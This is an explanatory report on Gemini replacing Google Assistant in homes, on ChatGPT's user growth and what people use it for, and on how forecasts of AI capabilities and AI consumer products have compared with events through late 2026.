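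The "fast" in that headline means "almost". Schenck expects Gemini to be the only choice on all of Google's hardware after August, but the announcement Schenck quotes mentions only home devices. The August deadline doesn't cover Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Google started adding Gemini to Android Auto in November 2025.

Every speaker Google has made under its own brand can already get Gemini for Home, Grush reports. Three of them lack the hardware to run Gemini Live, the mode for open-ended conversation: the original Google Home, the Nest Wifi point and the Google Home Max. The first Home Mini can run Live, although it cost far less than the Max.

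Speakers from other companies are in a worse position. Google says they will all get the basic features, but some Assistant features will probably disappear, and the rollout has been patchy. Some owners of Lenovo displays have the update, but Grush's Lenovo display and JBL Link View are still running Assistant. The JBL fails to understand Grush's searches more often since other devices in the household switched. Sonos uses its own commands, which can stop working completely, so Grush advises Sonos owners to wait for official support.

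Waiting is sensible because a household that moves to Gemini can't go back. The change applies to the whole account, including speakers that can't yet run the new assistant. Grush lost one cheap smart plug for good. Google's own speakers were "rocky at first", but even the oldest improved dramatically after updates in late November. If that improvement is typical, people who switch in August 2027 will have a smoother start than those who chose to switch in 2025.

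## ChatGPT's spread: how fast people took it up and what they do with it

By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. People who use ChatGPT get each new default model automatically, whereas households with a Google speaker have to opt in to Gemini until August 2027. Over the past two years, the models have changed far more than what people ask them to do.

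### From a million users to 1.2 billion

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly user as someone who has sent at least one message in the past seven days, so someone who asks a single question counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all week.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release on November 30, 2022, and 200 million weekly users by August 2024, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). The other milestones in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* and Samaa TV. The growth rates are calculated from these milestones.

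| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 8% |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 12% |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 10% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 4% |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 2% |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 12% |

ChatGPT's user growth has slowed a lot. OpenAI said in August 2025 that the number of weekly users had more than quadrupled in a year, after growing 2.5-fold the year before. In the year to August 2026 it grew 1.4-fold, or 1.5-fold measured from October to October. Some slowing was unavoidable, because another fourfold year would have meant 2.8 billion users. But the number of people added also fell, from roughly 500 million in the year to August 2025 to 300 million the following year.

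The jump in weekly users in September 2026 is hard to interpret. The News in Data points out that OpenAI called the figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products. Some of the rise may be real, since free users got unlimited text chats in August and many students went back to school in September. In October OpenAI applied the figure to ChatGPT itself, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026). OpenAI was still saying "over 1.2 billion" in early December.

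OpenAI's statements about its growth need checking against later totals. In February 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, The Decoder reported. At that rate, ChatGPT would have gone from 900 million users to a billion in about five weeks, but it took more than five months. The fast growth must have been brief, or Altman was measuring something else.

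The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. This outside estimate is broadly consistent with a weekly figure between 900 million and a billion, since a monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one.

ChatGPT reached a billion users in about 44 months, compared with 49 for TikTok and 103 for Facebook. The TikTok and Facebook figures are for monthly users, which is an easier target. By their owners' counts, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months and Gemini in about 41, but both came inside apps and phones that people already used. Companies also count generously. Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini in May was 662 million, while Google announced 900 million.

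ChatGPT's newer users also differ from its early ones. OpenAI says relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and most users now write mainly in a language other than English. Many of these people are unlikely to pay $20 a month for a better model.

### Trying it, using it weekly and relying on it

Independent surveys also find fast growth, but their questions differ. Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which includes ChatGPT and its rivals. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three.

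The comparison with the computer is a little unfair, because computers were expensive and took up desk space, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. But generative AI also spread about twice as fast as the internet, which was fairly cheap compared with a computer.

A year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of adults used generative AI, up 10 percentage points. That implies about 45% the year before, but the figure first published was "nearly 40%", so the series isn't perfectly consistent. The wording of the questions also matters. One of them, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data page, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", to which someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could honestly answer no.

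Trying ChatGPT, using it weekly and relying on it are different levels of use. Someone who asked it for a wedding toast in 2023 and never went back has only tried it. Someone who uses it to find a new recipe every Sunday is a weekly user but could easily manage with a cookbook. A shop owner who answers every foreign customer through ChatGPT relies on it and would be in trouble if it disappeared.

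Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts generative AI adoption at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users said they used it every week, but only a quarter said they did so every day. So about 55% of the people surveyed were weekly users and about 15% were daily users. The share who rely on it is probably smaller still, because a daily habit can be easy to give up.

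Paying is another sign of reliance, though an imperfect one, and more than nine in ten ChatGPT users still pay nothing. In February 2026, the 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users made up about 6.5% of weekly users. By December, OpenAI was reporting over 100 million paying users, or about 8%, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls ChatGPT's usage "a mile wide but an inch deep", noting that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. That daily average understates how active regular users are, because weekly users more than doubled during 2025 and many people had ChatGPT for only part of the year. In August 2025, OpenAI counted over three billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users, an average of about 30 a week each, so if most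 people send far fewer, a minority must send many more.

People use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI followed a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second result is weaker evidence of growing use, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, and that total can never fall.

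### What people ask for

The best-known study of ChatGPT conversations is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard published in September 2025. They sampled more than a million conversations from consumer accounts and used language models to sort the messages so that no person had to read them. Deming worked on both this study and the American surveys.

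*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes the instructions for a classifier of this kind. For each message, the model uses the conversation so far to label whether the message seems related to paid work. It also labels whether the user is asking for information or advice, wants ChatGPT to do a task such as drafting an email, or is only expressing something. Some messages are hard to classify. For example, a nurse who asks about back pain could be asking for a patient or for themselves.

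AllMind's *OpenAI releases first-of-kind study revealing how people are using ChatGPT* reports that non-work messages made up 73% of the total by mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Work use also grew, but more slowly. Practical guidance, such as advice and tutoring, accounted for about 29% of messages, while writing and looking for information accounted for about 24% each. In most writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on an existing text rather than write a new one.

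OpenAI now updates this research regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but leaves out company accounts and Codex, so it misses much professional use. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that guidance, writing and information were still the three leading uses. The fastest-growing use was multimedia, such as making or analyzing pictures, which made up 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to do a task.

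The shift towards personal use seems to have stopped. Work made up about 30% of messages worldwide in early 2026, slightly more than in mid-2025, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. Estimates of the work share depend on whose conversations researchers can get. The SMEStreet report gives 35% for India, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same title as the 2025 study, found only 18.5% in its Indian sample, which was young and included many students.

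That paper also covers Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness was the most common topic of personal use in all four countries, but the next most common topics differed. Nigerians asked for creative writing and news, Pakistanis for Urdu–English translation and answers to religious questions, and Brazilians for help reflecting on their lives.

### Which requests need a better model

A much stronger model would improve some of these conversations a lot and others hardly at all. The table gives a judgment for six typical requests, based on the kinds of use in these studies and on the test results for older and newer models.

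| Request | A model from 2024 | What a much stronger model would add | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an email more polite | Does it well | Very little | Rarely |
| Explain a school maths problem | Does it well up to a point | Correct answers to much harder problems | Only on hard problems |
| Look up a fact | Usually right, sometimes wrong with confidence | Fewer errors | Only by checking |
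| Ask about a symptom | Gives sensible general advice | Better questions and fewer missed dangers | Often not |
| Edit a family photo | Does it poorly | A usable picture | At once |
| Compare a year of bills with every tariff | Needs constant help | A finished job | At once |

Writing is the clearest example of something older models already do well. In 2024 they could shorten an email to a landlord, as current models can. Models still differ in style, though, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

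Health advice is different because an improvement can matter a great deal without users noticing it. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, a weak model and a strong one may both reply in calm, well-written prose, and the person usually can't tell which answer is wrong. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Luna made far fewer factual errors than its predecessor is therefore good news for users, even if they never notice the change.

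OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and multimedia's share of messages then rose to 7.8%. The share was over 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI links the increase to the release, which is plausible because people can easily see that pictures have improved and think of more to ask for.

ChatGPT usage used to surge after every big upgrade to the model, but in 2025 some OpenAI employees saw a worrying change in how users reacted, according to Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*. One possible reason is that the old model already handled most requests well, which gave people little reason to react to a better one. Competition from Gemini could also have held down usage, so the change doesn't prove that users had stopped noticing improvements.

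### Few people use the strongest models

Before GPT-5, very few people selected a reasoning model from ChatGPT's menu. Altman, quoted in Willison (2025), said the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% with GPT-5. Among Plus subscribers, who paid partly for access to those models, it rose from 7% to 24%.

These figures date from August 10, 2025, three days after GPT-5 came out. The increase came from GPT-5's automatic switching, not from anything users had learned in those three days. Free users lost automatic switching that December, so the 7% may well have fallen since.

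OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what people use them for a "capability overhang". Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures this gap by counting the reasoning tokens ChatGPT uses for each person. Among Plus subscribers, power users (those at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. They used almost three times as many per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber.

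Even at companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, 14% of active users had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis, and 12% had never used search. OpenAI presents this as a sign of unused potential, but it also means that 86% had tried reasoning at least once, though far fewer use it routinely at work.

The size of the overhang is a poor measure of how much people are missing, because reasoning tokens measure computation rather than the value of the answer. OpenAI also benefits when customers believe they should use its products more. But the comparison covers only paying users, and the gap between power users and the typical free user is almost certainly larger.

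OpenAI and Evans disagree about why people don't use ChatGPT more. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Simo writes that the models can do far more than most people experience, and that the company's job is to turn research into useful products. Evans suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT isn't yet a product people need. He argues that a better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to ask this week, because the problem may be the empty text box on the screen.

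Both could be right about different people. A student who gets wrong answers in physics would benefit from one tap on the Think button, while someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month and is satisfied each time has no complaint that a better model could fix.

### Fast updates and slow habits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, roughly as electricity and computers did, because a technology has to pass through several stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and finally people and organizations change how they work to take advantage of them. Progress in the laboratory directly speeds up only the first stage.

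Their model for the last stage is how factories adopted electric motors. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the adoption surveys, pointing out that comparing generative AI with the personal computer ignores the price of a computer and how much people use each technology. The early American survey implied that people used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Measured by how much people use it, they say, AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer.

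The best reply to the comparison with factory motors is that OpenAI can replace ChatGPT everywhere at once. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, makes the commercial version of this argument in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), where she writes that new capabilities have "a direct route to customers through products they already use". When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, paying users began to get it first and free users followed a day later. Neither group had to do anything to receive it.

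The user numbers support the reply, at least about the model. Between mid-2024 and October 2026, OpenAI changed the default model for free users seven times, and no free user had to change a habit. The share of free users using reasoning models rose just as quickly, from under 1% to 7%.

The way people use ChatGPT supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Guidance, information and writing were the most common uses in both 2025 and 2026, although the free model improved a great deal in between. Only about a quarter of generative AI users use it every day. Organizations also seem to be adopting AI more slowly than individuals. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. These figures come from different surveys, and the firm survey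 gives small and large firms equal weight, but the gap is what one would expect if many workers started using ChatGPT on their own.

Neither side's view explains the growth of multimedia use very well. An update alone can't account for it, since people also had to start asking for pictures. But their habits changed within months, much faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They could fairly answer that making a birthday card is a much smaller change than reorganizing a hospital, but most of the changes we can measure in a consumer assistant's use are small ones like this.

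Fast updates can also remove features, as when free users lost automatic reasoning. They help users only when the company wants to spend money on serving them.

Today's ChatGPT models will therefore almost certainly be gone by 2028, whether or not people's habits change. It is much less certain that they will seem primitive, which depends on what people use assistants for. People who still ask for recipes and polite emails in 2029 might struggle to tell which model had answered, while those who let an assistant handle their household bills would find today's ChatGPT badly limited.

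OpenAI is trying to get around users' habits by building an assistant that offers help unprompted. The Decoder describes the company's plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that also knows a user's goals and remembers context. OpenAI gave its December user figures at a briefing on personal AI agents. A super assistant could notice that an insurance policy is about to renew and find a cheaper one without the user having to think of asking. But the user would still have to decide to let it read the policy.

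## Forecasts of AI progress and of consumer products, checked against events

Technology companies have been promising something like OpenAI's super assistant for decades, and it has usually taken longer than they said. AI models, however, have mostly gained abilities sooner than forecast, at least since 2022. If both patterns hold, today's models will fall behind sooner than experts expect, while products built on better ones will arrive later than companies promise. The evidence is stronger for the first pattern than for the second, and people slightly misremember some of the best-known forecasts.

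### What forecasters expected of the models

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and biology or superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They could revise their answers until October 31, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI.

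| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

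Language models improved at almost everything at once, so the superforecasters and the experts probably each made one big mistake about the four results rather than four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend.

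The institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The experts estimated a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and a 20% chance by 2030, according to the writer Victoria Bazir. OpenAI's models solved one of the problems in September 2026, after working for 88 hours.

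Ajeya Cotra's forecast is easier to score because it has a number and a date. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra called this much too conservative. With ten months to go, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the longest time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

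On November 20, METR published results from a longer set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Cotra's January forecast was therefore too low, but the March correction may turn out too high. The comparison is loose because the new tasks include more open-ended ones, and a few weeks of the year remain.

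The expert panel also underestimated how fast this measure would rise. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the 80% horizon is still about a sixth of the 50% horizon, it had reached between six and seven hours by November.

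The median expert on the panel gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026, less than one and a half doublings short of eight. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, it would reach eight hours by about October 2026. Both the experts' forecast and the superforecasters' median of 2028 look late.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time, then about three and a half months, would start to lengthen that year and return to seven months in 2027. This was a best guess, and the post acknowledged that progress might speed up instead. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November, so the slowdown had not shown up by then. But a slowdown in the last few months would have little effect on a trend fitted to several years of models, and the forecast also covers 2027.

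### Some forecasts were too fast

The best-known counterexample is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman ability during 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of superhuman AI, were somewhat later. People often treat 2027 as the group's central forecast.

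The scenario also made specific predictions for 2025, which two of its authors later graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate the pair raised to roughly 75% in July. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The actual figure was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated scores on this benchmark, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the result was 81%.

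Ryan Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that this could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was about two and a quarter hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Greenblatt had considered eight hours plausible rather than likely, so the gap overstates his error.

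People who follow AI closely therefore expected too much for 2025 and then, in several cases, too little for 2026. The low forecasts were partly an overcorrection. Forecasters had just seen the fast scenarios fail, so they had good reason to be cautious in January 2026, about a month before Opus 4.6 came out.

### Chatbots in 2016 and gadgets in 2024

In March 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "bots are the new apps". Two weeks later, Facebook let companies build chatbots inside its Messenger app, and Mark Zuckerberg showed how to order flowers by sending a message. Businesses built tens of thousands of bots within months. But most of the bots matched a message to prepared replies, much as the older Siri matched speech to commands, and they failed when a customer phrased something unexpectedly. Customers could also order flowers faster by tapping a picture than by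 typing to a bot.

By September of that year, David Marcus, who ran Messenger, was saying that the bots had been overhyped. Facebook closed M, its own assistant, in January 2018. It had offered M to only a small number of people, and human workers had done much of the assistant's work. Nadella had given no date, so this forecast is hard to score. People now talk to a chatbot for many things they once used an app or website for, but that change took at least seven years and required a new kind of model.

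Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, unveiled its AI Pin on November 9, 2023. The Pin was a small computer that clipped to a jacket, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. It reached customers in April 2024, and reviewers found it slow, often wrong and prone to overheating. Humane had hoped to sell about 100,000 in the first year but shipped about 10,000, and for part of the summer more customers returned a Pin than bought one.

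In February 2025, HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million. The Pins stopped working at the end of that month, after about ten months of service. Some buyers were left with a $699 device that could do almost nothing, because it relied on Humane's servers for its computing. A better AI model could have reduced the Pin's errors, but it would not have fixed the heat or the display, which was faint in sunlight.

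The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device, reached customers in the same month as the Pin. Its maker had promised a model that could learn to operate people's apps for them. At launch it worked with four services, including Uber and Spotify, all of which its owners could already use on their phones. Both companies asked people to carry another device before its assistant was clearly better than a phone.

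### Gates's five years

Bill Gates published *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* (Gates, 2023) on the day Humane unveiled the Pin. He complained that people have to choose a different app for each task, and predicted that "in the next five years, this will change completely". People would instead tell a device, in everyday language, what they wanted. Gates had described such agents before, in a 1995 book, and had been too early.

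The five years end in November 2028, so nobody can judge the prediction yet. It also contains two claims, and one may prove true while the other proves false. Fortune (2023) reported that Gates expected anyone online to be able to have an AI assistant of this kind. This claim is about availability and could be roughly true by 2028. Siri AI, for example, can already act inside some apps for owners of recent iPhones.

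Three years in, the prediction that computer use will change completely looks behind schedule. People still mostly ask ChatGPT for advice, information and help with writing, then do the rest themselves in other apps. Someone planning a party can get a guest list, a menu and a polite invitation from ChatGPT, but will probably still open a calendar, a messaging app and a supermarket's website. For the prediction to come true in full, many people would have to change these habits in less than two years.

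*AI 2027* was more accurate on this point. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, and that the agents would "struggle to get widespread usage". Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that correct, citing ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI advertised by having it book a trip. They were assessing their own forecast, but the low use of agents in 2025 isn't in serious dispute.

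### The forecasts in one table

"Too slow" means that events came sooner or went further than the forecast, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Average chance of four AI results: 10% (superforecasters), 25% (experts) | October 2022 | All four happened | Too slow |
| AI's rate of progress during 2025, in *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | Too fast |
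| 20% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 2025 | Solved in September 2026 | Too slow |
| Cotra: 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours by November, on new tasks | Too slow |
| *METR Time Horizons*: doubling times lengthen during 2026 and 2027 | Early 2026 | About 3.6 months in November 2026 | Too slow so far |
| Expert panel: 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Probably too slow |
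| **Products** | | | |
| Chatbots become the new apps | March 2016 | Companies lost interest within two years | Too fast |
| Gates: agents completely change how people use computers by November 2028 | November 2023 | Available to some, little change in habits | Undecided, behind so far |
| Humane sells 100,000 AI Pins in a year | 2024 | About 10,000, then withdrawn | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: personal agents struggle to find users in mid-2025 | April 2025 | They did | About right |
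| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | April 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

Five of the six capability forecasts were too slow, or look too slow so far. This supports the first pattern fairly well, although three of the five concern METR's time horizon in the same year and so aren't independent.

The product forecasts are more mixed. Those that were clearly too fast came from companies with something to sell, including Apple's first dates for the new Siri. Announcing a product early can interest investors and discourage customers from buying a rival's. *AI 2027*, which had no product to sell, was right about agents and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Forecasters in the separate survey underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. So spending on existing AI products grew faster than outsiders expected, while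 new kinds of product did worse than the companies launching them had hoped.

The 2022 tournament gives a cleaner comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. They underestimated progress in AI and greatly overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000. Like gadgets, those technologies need factories and customers, while a higher benchmark score needs only a better model. However, two green technologies are a small sample, and neither is a consumer product.

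### Well-remembered forecasts are a biased sample

These forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember predictions that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as close to a reasonable history of the following four years. OpenAI hired him a year later. Had the post been wrong, few people would be citing it now. The Humane Pin is famous because it failed. Hardly anyone remembers a correct forecast of a small improvement, such as slightly better dictation on next year's phone.

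Success stories are also reported selectively. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and that it now has. His evidence includes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. The founder's claim may well be true, but founders whose AI lost money had less reason to report their results.

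Scoring forecasts before their deadlines adds another bias, which makes capability forecasts seem to underestimate progress more than they do. The panel's 20% for a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 can be scored in 2026 only because the event has already happened. If it hadn't, the question would still be open and wouldn't be in the table. A fair count has to wait until all the questions from the same survey have closed, and the tournament's next large group closes in 2030.

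Forecasts also change as people repeat them. The panel's survey asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress by then as "rapid". The panel's 2025 report made the answer, 23%, look like the probability that progress would be rapid. A reader pointed out the mistake in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute then changed the wording.

### Why such forecasts miss

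A trend can change slope. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025, about 400 days before the end of 2026. The answer depends heavily on how fast the horizon doubles:

every 207 days: 4.9 hours × 2^(400/207) ≈ 19 hours

every 131 days: 4.9 hours × 2^(400/131) ≈ 41 hours

The first rate is the long-run average that METR published in 2025. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, and raised the forecast from just under 20 hours to 24. Later the same month, METR published the second rate. A forecast based on it would have almost exactly matched the working week that The Information reported. Continuing a trend is a good method, but a forecaster has to choose which trend to continue, and much of the forecast period may be over before a new slope is clear in the data.

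Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure further progress. In February METR called its tasks "nearly saturated". They measured time horizons reliably only up to about 16 hours, so they could not have shown whether models had reached Cotra's 24 hours. A new set of harder tasks solves this problem, but its results are not directly comparable with the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with charts that show how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, especially when a benchmark expands to include longer tasks.

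Forecasters may also predict the measure correctly and still be wrong about what people care about. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone deciding whether an elderly parent should move house needs this kind of judgment. A forecast that the time horizon would reach 40 hours could be accurate and still mislead that person about how much help to expect.

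Product release dates are also hard to forecast because they depend on decisions that no one can predict from benchmarks, including the company's own. Apple, for example, had a version of the new Siri working in 2024 but held it back because it wasn't reliable enough.

Regulators can hold up a product that already works. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He is apparently talking about driverless taxis, whose abilities improve quickly but reach the public more slowly because companies have to deal with different rules in each city. He expects driverless cars to be nearly everywhere eventually, but a forecast based only on how well they drive would predict that far too soon.

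AI assistants also depend on chip suppliers. In late November 2026, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its export rules, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A company planning to run an assistant from a new data center in Malaysia would have to find computing power elsewhere or wait, however good its model was.

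### What forecasters now expect, and what it means for assistants by 2029

The shortest current timelines come from the AI Futures Project. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

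They reached these dates in several ways, and most of the simple extrapolations fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods start from figures about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group's views have also changed a lot in a year. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median for the same milestone had been in the early 2030s that February.

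If the group is right, today's assistants will be far outperformed by 2029. An AI that could do any office job could also compare energy tariffs and argue with an airline about a refund. If free models still trailed the best by about a year, ordinary users could have one by the end of 2028. But the group forecasts only when such an AI will exist, which is no reason to expect that lag to hold. A company that had one might prefer to sell access to it to businesses.

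The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has nearly the same view, but with a later date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on November 13, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

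Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. AI went from failing at high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, mostly by persistently combining known ideas. Patel thinks this approach works even better in AI research, because companies care much more about whether a new training method works than about why it works. The argument applies less well to consumer products, because nobody can quickly run ten thousand experiments to learn whether a wedding toast will offend a guest.

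Some of Patel's own evidence also points to a problem with price. By the end of August, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers were each using more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, a $20 monthly subscription would cover about four minutes of use. Costs fall quickly, but in 2029 the AI that speeds up research could still be very different from the AI in a free app.

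One reader with an office job told Patel that the progress described in the essay was "not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that today's models lack the basic ability to learn on the job, and calls it naive to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. The forecast therefore depends on AI researchers, human or artificial, fixing that weakness. An assistant that learned from its user would make today's assistants look primitive by 2029, even if the rest of Patel's forecast failed.

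The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that AI is automating AI research, but don't show that superhuman researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. People with longer timelines often think this step needs data from outside AI research, such as data on household tasks, which takes time to collect. If this objection is right, an assistant in 2029 might be excellent with spreadsheets but still bad at planning a family holiday.

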